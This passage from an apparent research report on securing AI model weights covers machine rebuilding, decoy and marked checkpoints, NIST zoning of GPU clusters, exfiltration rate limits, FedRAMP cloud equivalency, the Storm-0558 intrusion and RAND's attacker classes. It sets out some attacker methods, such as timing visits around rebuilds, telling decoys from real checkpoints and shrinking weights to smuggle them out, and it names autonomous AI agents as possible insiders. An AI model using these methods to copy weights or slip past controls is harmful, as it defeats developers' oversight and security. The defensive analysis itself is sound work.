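| 20 | 12 | 0% |
| 20 | 24 | 17% |
| 20 | 168 (one week) | 88% |
| 3 | 24 | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% |

A persistent intruder will come back, and a 17% chance of success per visit becomes 84% over ten visits. An intruder who learns the rebuild schedule can arrive just after a rebuild and will then finish whenever T is shorter than R. Rebuilding at unpredictable times prevents this timing.

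The table also shows that a daily rebuild will usually come too late if AI attackers can gain privileged access in about three hours.

The calculation assumes that a rebuild removes everything the intruder has gained, but the intruder keeps what they have learned. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours, with 30 spent mapping the network and 10 on a final step that the intruder must finish in one stay. If the company rebuilds every 12 hours, the intruder can still map the network over three visits and complete the final step on the fourth. The number to compare with R is therefore the length of the longest uninterrupted step, not the length of the whole attack.

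If a company rebuilds its machines one at a time, an intruder can also keep a foothold by moving from a machine that is due for rebuilding to one that has just been rebuilt. Rebuilding a whole group at once prevents this, but the company can't use those machines until the rebuild is finished.

A normal rebuild does not remove malicious code from firmware, so an intruder with code there can take as long as the attack requires, however often the system is rebuilt. Rebuilding therefore depends on the separate requirement to protect boot firmware.

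An intruder with stolen credentials can log in again after a company rebuilds a server. If the company rebuilds it every four hours but lets a password stay valid for 90 days, the intruder can keep returning for up to 90 days. To prevent this, the company has to make credentials expire about as often as it rebuilds its servers, or require something a thief can't copy, such as a physical key.

If the copy that the company rebuilds from contains the flaw the intruder used, each rebuild restores the way in, so the company has to update the copy as well. If the intruder has tampered with the copy, each rebuild reinstalls their malicious code. NIST's requirement for trusted sources addresses tampering, and NIST suggests using read-only media or secure offline storage.

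Even a slow rebuild schedule makes long stays harder. If nobody rebuilds the machines, an intruder can often stay on a network undisturbed for a year. If the company rebuilds them weekly and no foothold survives, the intruder has to break in 52 times. If the company has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, it has a 93% chance of noticing at least one. This benefit matters most against an APT that only wants to be in position for a later attack.

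Deleting information, by contrast, reduces what an intruder can find. A company that deletes old design files when a project ends protects them from later theft, but not from an intruder who had access before the deletion.

### Decoy and marked checkpoints

A model developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training. It could place decoy checkpoints beside the real ones and raise an alarm when anybody opens a decoy. If an intruder chose at random among one real file and nine decoys, they would open a decoy first nine times out of ten.

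A careful intruder would use the logs and settings of training and customer-facing systems, which read the real files constantly, to identify those files instead of choosing at random. The developer would have to make some of its systems appear to use the decoys as well. It would also have to exempt backup and scanning software, which opens every file and would otherwise set off false alarms every night.

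A decoy file of random numbers is safe to lose, but a thief with suitable hardware can discover in minutes that it doesn't work. An older, weaker model would pass a quick test, but it might be worth stealing. Random numbers may be good enough for detection, because the alarm goes off before the thief has tested the file.

Developers can also set up decoy AI services. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes an earlier system, HIVE-AI, that imitated five kinds of AI service and received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 internet addresses in 20 days. These requests show that people scan for exposed AI systems, but a state looking for a particular company's weights might not touch a decoy.

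Marking works best if each copy of the weights is slightly different. The developer might change a few numbers in each copy and record the changes, or train each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If the weights appeared online, the mark would show which copy had leaked, which would help narrow down where the theft took place. Further training by the thief might weaken the mark.

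A mark helps only if the developer can examine or query the stolen model. Criminals who sell or publish weights may give the developer that chance. An intelligence service that runs them on its own isolated computers won't, and the isolation would also stop hidden software from contacting the owner. Marking is therefore weakest against the attackers for whom NIST wrote the enhanced requirements.

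### Clusters built on one vendor's chips

Developers generally train a large model on thousands of identical chips from one vendor, with the same supporting software on every machine. A single flaw in that software, or a component tampered with at the factory, could expose all of them, which is what heterogeneity is supposed to prevent.

Mixing chips inside the cluster would be expensive, because the developer would have to tune its training software for each kind, and the faster chips would often wait for the slower ones. It might not protect the weights either. If machines of both kinds hold the full weights, an intruder needs to defeat only the weaker kind, as with the two servers running different software.

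Diversity is easier to apply and more useful on the route that stolen weights would take out of the cluster. The developer could use one vendor's equipment for the internal gateway and another's for the outer firewall, and run the export-approval system on software that neither of them uses. An intruder would then need to defeat each of several unrelated products. These machines number in the dozens, so the developer can vary them without slowing the training run.

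### Rebuilding during a training run

A training run can last for months, and its machines depend on each other's results at every step. If the developer removes one, the others usually have to stop, load the latest checkpoint and resume with a replacement. This limits when the developer can rebuild machines.

If rebuilding and restarting the whole cluster takes one hour, doing it every R hours uses 1/R of the cluster's time. That is about 0.6% for a weekly rebuild, 4% for a daily one and 33% for one every three hours. A developer might accept weekly rebuilds and perhaps daily ones. But of these schedules, only the three-hour one would reliably interrupt an attacker who needs a little over three hours, and no developer is likely to give up a third of its computing power for that.

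Weekly rebuilds would still remove intruders who plan to wait until training ends, when the weights are most valuable. Each rebuild would have to check the firmware on the chips, network cards and main computers, or an intruder could survive.

Deleting checkpoints costs much less. A run that saves one every four hours for 90 days produces 540. Many of the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model, and each is another file to protect. The developer needs the latest few to recover from failures and perhaps a small selection for research. It can delete the rest or move them to offline storage. The cluster still needs access to the latest checkpoint, so an intruder who reaches the cluster can take it.

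The developer can rebuild the machines around the cluster much more often than the cluster itself, because administrators' workstations, login servers and gateways hold little data that has to be kept overnight. An intruder who starts by phishing an employee will probably have to pass through at least one of these machines, so rebuilding them hourly could interrupt an attack that a weekly rebuild of the cluster would not.

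## Can a GPU training cluster be fenced off as an enclave?

A developer can separate a training cluster from the rest of its network fairly easily, because a cluster has few outside connections and often runs on dedicated hardware. Protecting the weights inside the enclave is harder, because thousands of machines exchange them at speeds that make encryption and inspection difficult. The developer also has to copy the weights out of the enclave before customers can use the model.

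### Which machines the requirements cover

Scoping lets a company avoid securing everything it owns. Both tiers apply only to components that handle or protect the information. In the enhanced tier, however, agencies can add components that offer a direct attack path. In the 2021 edition, Ross and Pillitteri also include outside services that handle the information or protect the system, so a contractor can't shrink its enclave by paying another company to run part of it.

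Consider an imaginary manufacturer with 80 computers and network devices, which keeps designated drawings in an enclave:

| Equipment | Number | In scope for the baseline? | In scope for the enhanced tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' workstations | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| File server | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Computers that send drawings to machine tools | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Firewall, login server and log server | 3 | Yes, because they protect the others | Yes |
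| Administrators' laptops, kept outside the enclave | 2 | Arguable | Yes, as a direct attack path |
| Sales, payroll and other office equipment | 62 | No | No |

The baseline covers 16 of the 80 devices, or 18 if an assessor counts the laptops. The company can run the other 62 as it likes. If the drawings were on the main office network, the baseline would cover all 80.

The saving depends on real separation, whether physical or logical. CMMC guidance from the University of Hawaii describes physical separation as having no wired or wireless connection, so staff must move data by hand, for instance on a USB drive. Few training clusters could work that way, because they take in large amounts of data and many people use them remotely. A developer will normally have to rely on logical separation for at least some connections.

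### A training cluster in four zones

A developer that wanted to borrow this approach would replace "CUI" with "weights" in the standards and ask which machines hold the weights. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), helps with this by dividing an AI data center's computing environment into four zones. NIST released the draft on 27 July 2026 in response to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The zones come from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing Security*, SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024).

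The table applies the zones to weights. Accelerators are the specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic.

| Zone | Main contents | Where the weights are | Who or what can reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Servers full of accelerators, and the fast networks between them | In accelerator memory during training and inference | Training and inference software, researchers' jobs, administrators |
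| Data storage | Disks, object storage and shared file systems | In checkpoints and finished models | Any job with permission to read the files, storage administrators |
| Access | Login machines, data transfer machines, the gateway for customers' requests | Passing through, when somebody exports a copy | Researchers and administrators who log in, transfer software |
| Management | Job scheduler, user accounts, configuration and monitoring tools | Usually nowhere | Administrators, who control the machines that hold copies |

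Suppose a researcher wants to test last night's checkpoint. She logs in through the access zone and submits a job. The scheduler, in the management zone, assigns the job to servers, which read the checkpoint from storage and load it into accelerator memory. A model too big for one accelerator is split across several, but storage holds the complete checkpoint. If the developer later releases the model, inference servers load the same weights to answer customers' requests.

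A job that can read the checkpoint to run it can usually copy it too. NIST's supercomputer guidance bars ordinary users from logging in to storage servers but lets their jobs use the files through a shared file system. A developer could reduce this risk by letting most researchers query a running model without access to its files. Researchers who modify the weights, and the tools they use, would still need the files. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents among the possible insiders, so an agent that runs experiments overnight needs limits on its access, just as its user does.

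### What fits the enclave model

A cluster has some advantages over the manufacturer's office. Users have to enter through the access zone, so the developer can check identities and watch traffic at a small number of points. Supercomputers rarely have wireless connections, and their operators prefer dedicated transfer machines to portable drives. A developer that owns the whole cluster can also keep payroll, email and web browsing off it.

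The uniformity of a cluster also helps. Office laptops vary in age and software, while thousands of servers in a cluster may start from the same software image. The developer can check that image once and then use device attestation, one of the enhanced requirements, to confirm that every server is running it.

But scoping doesn't save a developer much inside the cluster; the savings come from excluding its offices. The manufacturer left out 62 of its 80 devices, whereas nearly every server in the developer's computing zone holds part of the weights during a large training run. The storage zone holds complete copies, and the other two zones control access to both. All four zones are therefore in scope, including the company's most expensive equipment.

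### Controls that NIST adapts for speed

NIST has already worked out how its ordinary controls could apply to very fast systems. Its guide, SP 800-234, is an overlay, which means a set of adjustments to an existing baseline. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline, as SP 800-171 does, so it gives a fair idea of how the first tier would have to change in a training cluster. The final version by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapts 60 controls. The draft, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, also had 60 adapted controls, out of 288 in total, and these are some of its adjustments:

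| Ordinary control | Adjustment in the draft | Consequence for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt data in transit | Private networks that outsiders can't address may replace encryption inside the system | An intruder on the internal network may be able to read weights as they pass |
| Inspect data flows | Operators may inspect a duplicate of the traffic and leave the original unimpeded | Inspection can raise an alarm but can't hold back the file |
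| Log events | The management zone gets the most detail, followed by access, storage and computing | Logging is thinnest where the weights are |
| Require multifactor authentication | Users need it to enter, but may then move between machines under the same identity | One hijacked session may open many machines |
| Allow only approved software | Operators may let users run programs they wrote themselves | A researcher's account can run a program that copies files |
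| Scan for flaws and malicious code | Operators may reduce scanning, or scan one of several identical machines | Malicious code on an unscanned machine may go unnoticed |

These adjustments are reasonable for the systems Guo and colleagues had in mind. Most of them work at national laboratories, universities and research agencies, where scientists run their own programs and a slow machine wastes public money. They also add safeguards. For example, operators should clear one user's data from an accelerator before assigning the accelerator to another user, and access to the management zone should go through an approved gateway, separate from the paths ordinary users take.

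A late checkpoint from AI training is valuable in itself, but the draft overlay's discussion of backups treats intermediate results as having "little innate value". That assumption may be true of a half-finished climate simulation.

A developer could also be stricter than a public laboratory. It knows months ahead which program will run its main training job, so it can approve that program and block all other programs on those machines. Researchers who want to try new code could use a smaller cluster with less valuable models. This would be less convenient for them, and the company could no longer lend idle accelerators to whoever needs them that day.

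Encryption is the hardest of these controls to restore. The accelerators in a large run constantly exchange results, often through remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory with very little work by either processor. If encryption slows each exchange, the whole run slows down. Guo and colleagues expect better hardware to make internal encryption feasible eventually. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend confidential computing, in which the chip isolates and encrypts data while working on them, so that even the data center's operators can't read them. This would protect weights in memory, but not from a user who has permission to export them.

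### Management controllers, repairs and shared storage

Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on its main circuit board. Administrators use it to restart the server remotely, change its startup settings and install firmware. It works independently of the operating system, so software on the server may not detect what an intruder does through it. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses, including insecure remote access and ways to move from the controller to the server.

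A cluster of 80,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, has 10,000 servers, each with one of these controllers connected to a management network. If that network had a second connection to the office, an attacker could bypass a well-guarded firewall at the enclave's edge and steal everything inside. Accelerators, network cards and storage controllers also run their own firmware, and the developer can't inspect all of it.

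Repairs also create openings in the enclave. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians keep entering the building and failed parts keep leaving it. The baseline already requires companies to wipe or destroy drives before disposal and to supervise visitors. Those duties are harder to carry out several times a day, with a costly training run on hold for the replacement, than twice a year in a machine shop.

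Guo and colleagues consider it infeasible to regularly check the integrity of an entire shared file system of this size, and scanning it for malicious code may be impractical for the same reason. But checkpoints are a tiny fraction of the files, so a developer could move them to a separate storage system with its own administrators and full logging. The training job would still need to write to that system every few hours, but very few people would need to read from it.

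Some developers now train one model across several data centers. Guo and Tomlinson mention that Microsoft links its sites with dedicated fiber-optic cables. Such a developer needs an enclave that spans hundreds of miles, and an attacker may try to intercept its very fast links outside any of its buildings. Encryption is more important on those links than inside a locked hall, because a private address doesn't protect traffic on a tapped cable. A developer that rents capacity from a cloud company also gives that company control of part of the boundary.

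### Copies that leave for inference

The manufacturer can keep its drawings in the enclave until it has made the part. An AI developer earns money by running the model for customers, often at several sites. Each site needs at least one complete copy of the model, and the enclave has to include every copy.

If each site had, for illustration, a 2% chance of losing its copy of the weights in a given year, and the sites failed independently, one training site and ten inference sites together would have about a 20% chance of at least one theft. Shared software would make the failures less independent, but adding sites would still raise the risk because a thief needs to breach only the weakest one.

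Inference sites are also more exposed. In Guo and Tomlinson's design, a gateway in the access zone accepts outside requests and passes them to servers that hold the weights. Developers can design the gateway to forward only text or other permitted content, never files. Anyone who can send requests can still attempt distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model to imitate it. Boundary controls on files can't prevent this copying, because the weights never leave the enclave.

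RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes stricter inference sites, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and argues that developers can build them with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions limit general use. A developer might serve its most dangerous model from such a site and offer a weaker one to the public from ordinary sites.

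### Limiting how fast weights can leave

A large model's weights are harder to smuggle out than a manufacturer's drawings because they take up far more space. A drawing may be a few megabytes, small enough to hide in an email. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centers could limit how fast data cross their boundary.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An intruder needs about 4.4 hours (16,000 seconds) to send it out at 1 gigabit per second, and about 18.5 days (1.6 million seconds) at 10 megabits per second.

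The intruder can shrink the file by converting the model from two bytes per parameter to one byte or even half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. Guo and Tomlinson report that data centers increasingly use one-byte number formats.

| Bytes per parameter | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
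| 1 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 0.5 | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

These times assume that the intruder can use the whole connection. If legitimate traffic takes up 8 of the 10 megabits, sending out the full file takes about 93 days. But an intruder who uses only 1% of a 1-gigabit connection finishes in 18.5 days and may be very hard to spot. The limit therefore has to be close to what the site needs.

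Limits on the rate of outgoing data protect a training site much better than a busy inference site. A training site needs little outgoing capacity because most of its data flow inward, while an inference site has to send answers to its customers. If each answer streams at 200 bytes per second, 10 megabits per second can carry about 6,250 answers at once, ignoring overhead. A service with 600,000 simultaneous users would need almost 1 gigabit per second, which is enough for a thief to copy out the whole model in an afternoon. Images and video would require even more capacity.

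A limit only delays the transfer, so someone still has to find it before it finishes. A team that reviews unusual traffic every morning has many chances to do so in eighteen days, but an intruder who is prepared to stay for a year can wait that long. Rebuilding machines doesn't necessarily help, because the intruder can send the file in pieces and continue after each interruption. If an alarm goes off, the company may hesitate to disconnect a cluster in the middle of an expensive training run.

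The limit also leaves several routes open:

- A technician can carry 2 terabytes out on a single small drive.
- A smaller model leaves quickly. One with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 31 hours at 10 megabits per second.
- Source code and notes on training methods may fit in a few megabytes, and could help a rival build its own model.
- An administrator who can change the limit can raise it, unless the company requires a second person's approval.
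- Links to backup storage or another data center may bypass the limit altogether.

The developer itself creates one of these bypasses. At 10 megabits per second, it would need 18.5 days to send its own model to an inference site, so it will want a faster route, such as an encrypted drive that two employees carry or a connection that opens only after two people approve a particular file. An APT has good reason to study whichever route the developer chooses, since forging an export request may be easier than a month of slow uploads.

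### What the existing standards lack

In NIST's draft, Guo and Tomlinson report a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices specifically for AI data centers. An independent review by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reached a similar conclusion. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared common standards, including SP 800-171 and SP 800-53, with the design of a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that none were designed for this kind of data center.

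According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the standards don't treat weights, checkpoints and training runs as distinct assets, and the field has no common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering. A company could close this gap in definitions for itself in a week. The technical gap is harder to close, because many controls assume a point where a device can inspect and block traffic, and the networks between accelerators have no such point. Most of a cluster's traffic never crosses the outer boundary, where a firewall would ordinarily be placed.

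The foundation recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and recording where a cluster needs a substitute control. It would treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of the site. NIST's overlay for supercomputers starts from the moderate baseline, one step lower. For weights whose theft could do severe harm, the foundation's starting point fits NIST's grading better, although a stricter baseline will face the same limits on speed.

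Both documents compare written controls with an architecture, and neither reports an attack on a working cluster. They can show that the architecture has no place to apply a control, but not how often intruders would succeed as a result. The NIST draft is also only a first step, and as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it is voluntary for private companies, although NIST guidance has often been added to contracts later.

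Guo and Tomlinson limit their draft to the computing environment and leave the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to a related effort. The foundation adds that current data center standards rarely address emanations adequately. These are stray signals from electronic equipment that a nearby spy may be able to read. The draft therefore doesn't cover a technician who carries out data on a drive or a spy with a receiver in the building next door, and limiting the network connection wouldn't stop either of them.

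## What must a commercial cloud prove before it may hold controlled information?

A defense contractor may keep covered defense information in an outside company's cloud only if the service meets the government's Moderate baseline for cloud services, or an equivalent. The provider can show this with a federal authorization. Without one, the contractor needs an independent assessment with no deficiencies left unresolved. Both are better evidence of ordinary good security than of the ability to withstand an attack by a state.

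### The cloud rule in clause 7012

Clause 7012 requires a contractor's own systems to meet SP 800-171, as the cloud company AWS explains in *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*. If the contractor uses an outside cloud, it must "require and ensure" that the provider meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), created in 2011, is the government's shared process for checking the security of cloud services. An outside assessor tests a service, and federal agencies can reuse the results when they decide whether to use it.

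A cloud provider has to meet more requirements than the contractor does. Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo* puts SP 800-171 at 60% of NIST's moderate baseline, and FedRAMP's version of that baseline is larger. The additional requirements include contingency planning, so a machine shop that moves its drawings to an authorized cloud gets a provider that has to test its recovery plans.

In *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the Defense Department explains that encrypted CUI is still CUI, so a cloud service that stores it must meet the same baseline even if the contractor encrypts the files first. Yet the department lets contractors send encrypted CUI through ordinary network equipment without bringing that equipment into scope. An attacker can copy encrypted data in either place, so the department probably treats them differently because contractors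 can choose their storage provider but not every network between two offices.

### What the 2023 memorandum demands

The cloud rule dates from 2016, and contractors argued for years about what "equivalent" meant, according to Federal News Network's *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers*. The department answered in a memorandum dated 21 December 2023 and released in January 2024. It requires far more evidence than the department's earlier informal guidance, according to JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors*.

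A service with a FedRAMP Moderate authorization needs no further proof of equivalency. Any other service must "achieve 100 percent compliance" with the latest FedRAMP Moderate baseline, according to the memorandum quoted by Summit 7. A FedRAMP-recognized assessor must confirm this in an assessment that National Law Review describes as annual.

The contractor then needs what the memorandum calls a body of evidence, which has four main parts:

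- The system security plan, with attachments such as the inventory, the incident response plan and the contingency plan.
- The assessment plan, including the method for a yearly penetration test.
- The assessment report, with the test results and monthly scans of databases, infrastructure and web applications.
- The plan for fixing weaknesses, with a strategy for continuous monitoring.

The contractor has to check this material itself. The Defense Contract Management Agency's *FedRAMP BOE Checklist* (2024) has space to name the document reviewed for each item, and a statement in which a company representative attests that the service "meets the intent of the memo". A 40-person machine shop therefore has to approve a professional assessor's findings about a system far more complicated than its own, though it probably has nobody who could spot a weak penetration test.

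A provider must fix any weaknesses the assessor finds before its service counts as equivalent. Ignyte, a compliance software company, quotes a line that allows "operational" repair plans for problems that didn't come from the assessment. On that reading, a provider that passes in January and discovers a flaw in March can schedule the repair and remain equivalent. Summit 7 therefore goes too far when it describes the rule as a ban on all plans for later repairs.

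If intruders break into the cloud, the contractor is responsible for reporting the incident within 72 hours of discovering it, under clause 7012. But the contractor may not know about the break-in until the provider reports it. The contractor must confirm beforehand that the provider has a response plan and can notify the contractor of incidents. The provider must also follow the clause's rules on preserving evidence and giving the department access to it, which standard commercial contracts may not cover.

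### Is equivalency stricter than authorization?

Industry's main objection was that the department demanded full compliance from equivalent services when authorized ones didn't necessarily have to achieve it. A provider can receive an authorization with some findings still open. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General recorded in an audit that officials had agreed to ensure cloud providers "remediate vulnerabilities or document risk acceptance", so some known flaws can remain in authorized services if an official accepts the risk.

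The assessment firm Schellman replies in *FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Providers Explained* (2024), republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, that authorization tolerates some findings but also requires a government sponsor and a government review. With equivalency, no official examines the open findings, and a contractor has no obvious right to accept a risk to the government's information.

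That is a good reason to refuse serious flaws, but it is less convincing for trivial ones, because the department accepts some gaps in contractors' own networks. Under CMMC, a contractor can receive a conditional status with certain requirements unmet and take up to 180 days to meet them. The department could have given equivalent clouds a similar deadline for minor findings. Without one, a gap in a rented cloud can cause a contractor to fail even when similar gaps on its own file server would not.

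Even GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for defense contractors, needed the equivalency route for a while. Microsoft supplied evidence of equivalency on request until FedRAMP authorized the service on 26 December 2024, according to *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (carleysalmon, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog. A small provider with one useful engineering tool would find it much harder to pay for the same evidence.

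### FedRAMP changes, and the memorandum doesn't

FedRAMP began a redesign called 20x in 2025 and issued new rules for the whole program in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* explains that classes A to D replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and that providers must share more information in a form that software can read. FedRAMP will take no new certifications under Rev5, the older route, after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

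The new rules also require more frequent contact with customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) mentions quarterly reports and notice of some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes. Quick notice should help a contractor that has to report a break-in within 72 hours, if the provider detects it.

For Rev5 certifications, Class C corresponds to the old Moderate baseline, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Rev 5*. But the department's memorandum still refers to "Moderate", and contractors can't be sure the department will treat a Class C certification under 20x as equivalent to Moderate. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement raised this concern in August in *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026) and asked the department to align its rules. FedRAMP won't settle the matter, since its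 staff declined in April to take responsibility for the term "moderate equivalency", according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 2026*.

The department's July 2026 FAQ still refers contractors to the 2023 memorandum. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Equivalency* advises them to have an assessor map a service to FedRAMP's current requirements. The consultancy's advice is sensible, but the department hasn't endorsed it. A contractor that wants certainty can still choose a service with a Rev5 Moderate authorization, at least for the next two years.

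The proposed federal CUI rule would affect cloud customers indirectly. It adopts Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which requires contractors to document which security duties they share with outside providers and to monitor whether the providers comply. Many civilian contractors now leave the division of duties to the provider's standard terms, and they would have to document it themselves.

AI companies are among the early users of the new 20x process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, became the first company to complete the full process at Class C. ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot phase, and Anthropic's products were still in process. These certifications cover the services that agencies buy, which can include the copy of a model that runs inside the service.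 They don't cover the cluster where the developer trained the model unless the developer put that cluster inside the assessed boundary.

### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

A 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online is a useful test of the FedRAMP label because federal agencies were using the email service under a FedRAMP authorization. A group known as Storm-0558, associated with China, got in without needing anyone's password.

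When a user logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a small piece of data that serves as proof of the login. It signs the token with a secret key, and the mail servers trust any token with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could forge tokens and open mailboxes as if their owners had logged in. Multifactor authentication did not stop it, because the forged tokens indicated that the login was already complete.

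The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let tokens signed with it open the accounts of government agencies and companies too. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* lists 22 organizations and over 500 people among the victims, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

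The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes several failures that the authorization process had not caught:

- Microsoft created the key in 2016 and still accepted it in 2023. It had stopped replacing such keys in 2021, after a replacement contributed to an outage.
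- Its servers didn't properly separate keys for personal accounts from keys for organizations.
- It didn't detect the theft of the key or the forged tokens. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail and told Microsoft.
- The logs that revealed the access came with a more expensive license, so many customers didn't have them.

Microsoft also couldn't establish how the intruders had obtained the key. The Board judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*).

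An assessment could miss this. An assessor can confirm that a provider has a procedure for managing keys and can test a sample of systems. But to find the path Storm-0558 used, the assessor would have had to ask whether an old key from the consumer business could sign tokens for a government mailbox. The consumer sign-in system may not have looked like part of the government service.

The Board also found that other large cloud companies had security controls Microsoft lacked. Microsoft and those companies all held FedRAMP authorizations, so a customer couldn't tell from the authorization which provider protected its keys well. The Board recommended that FedRAMP be able to conduct special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents.

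This intrusion shows that an authorization doesn't prove a service can keep out a state attacker. An agency could have met every requirement of SP 800-171 on its own network and still lost its email, because the stolen key belonged to the provider. But a single intrusion doesn't show how often authorized clouds fail or how many attacks their controls have stopped.

### Training and serving models on rented machines

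An AI developer that rents computing power has to trust its provider in much the same way. Although clause 7012 generally doesn't cover its weights, the developer can borrow the document that the memorandum uses to divide the work. This is the customer responsibility matrix, a list of controls that shows who carries out each one. For a cluster of rented servers, a typical division would be:

| Task | Cloud provider | Developer |
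|---|---|---|
| Buildings and repairs | Guards the site, supervises technicians and destroys failed drives | Checks that the assessment covers the sites it uses |
| Firmware and host software | Updates and protects them | Asks for proof of their condition, since it usually can't inspect them |
| Training and inference software | Supplies standard images, if the developer wants them | Configures and updates whatever it installs |
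| Accounts | Runs the sign-in service and guards its keys | Decides who can read or export checkpoints |
| Encryption of stored weights | Supplies the tools | Turns encryption on and decides who holds the keys |
| Logs | Records activity and makes the records available | Keeps the records and reads them |
| Incidents | Investigates its own systems and notifies the developer | Looks for misuse of its own accounts and responds |

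The division of responsibility depends on the contract. A developer that rents whole physical servers may have to manage more of the software, while one that buys a managed inference service leaves most of it to the provider. Either way, somebody needs to go through the list line by line. One company quoted in the Coalition's letter warned that unclear boundaries lead to duplicated work and security gaps. Log review could easily become such a gap, because the provider and the customer may each assume that the other reads the logs.

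A provider's certification doesn't make up for a developer's mistakes. If the developer gives every researcher permission to download checkpoints, an intruder with one stolen account can take the weights from a certified cloud. The developer can fix those permissions in an afternoon, but it has much less power over the provider's firmware, technicians and signing keys. If the developer encrypts stored checkpoints with a key that only it holds, the provider can't read them in storage, but the accelerators still need the decrypted weights to run the model.

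A FedRAMP Moderate label covers some of the enhanced tier's requirements, such as regular penetration tests. But FedRAMP Moderate, like SP 800-171, derives from the moderate baseline, which is based on the potential harm from a breach rather than on who might attack. A provider can therefore earn the label without threat hunting or dual authorization. The enhanced requirements in SP 800-172 also include monitoring accounts for unusual use, which is how the State Department caught Storm-0558. Class D, which corresponds to the old High level, requires more but is also based on potential harm.

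If an agency applies enhanced requirements to a contractor's cloud service, the contractor needs evidence from the provider that the service meets each requirement, and the FedRAMP certificate doesn't include that evidence. The Defense Department has long planned to revise clause 7012 to refer to SP 800-172, but it had not published a proposal as of July 2026, according to Elevate Consult. An AI developer worried about state intruders would have to negotiate for the same evidence itself. It could start by asking how the provider stores its signing keys, how often it replaces them, and which of the provider's employees can reach the machines that hold the weights.

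## How does the attacker SP 800-172 assumes compare with the strongest state operations?

NIST's definition of an APT covers the largest operations a state can mount, but the measures in SP 800-172 better suit the routine operations of capable intelligence services. RAND has ranked attackers in much more detail and puts the Defense Department's version of the enhanced tier two levels below the top of its scale.

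In the 2025 draft of SP 800-172, Ross and Pillitteri leave the adversary's size and budget open and decline to specify which threats or attack scenarios would justify the enhanced requirements. An agency therefore can't tell from the draft whether its contractor should expect ten intruders or a thousand.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND (2024), sorts attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that should withstand it. These are RAND's definitions in brief:

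| Class | People | Budget | Time | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's own access |
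| OC4: standard state operations | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | As in OC4, plus access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations rather than countries, so a company may face either an OC4 or an OC5 operation from the same intelligence service, depending on how badly the service wants what the company has. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

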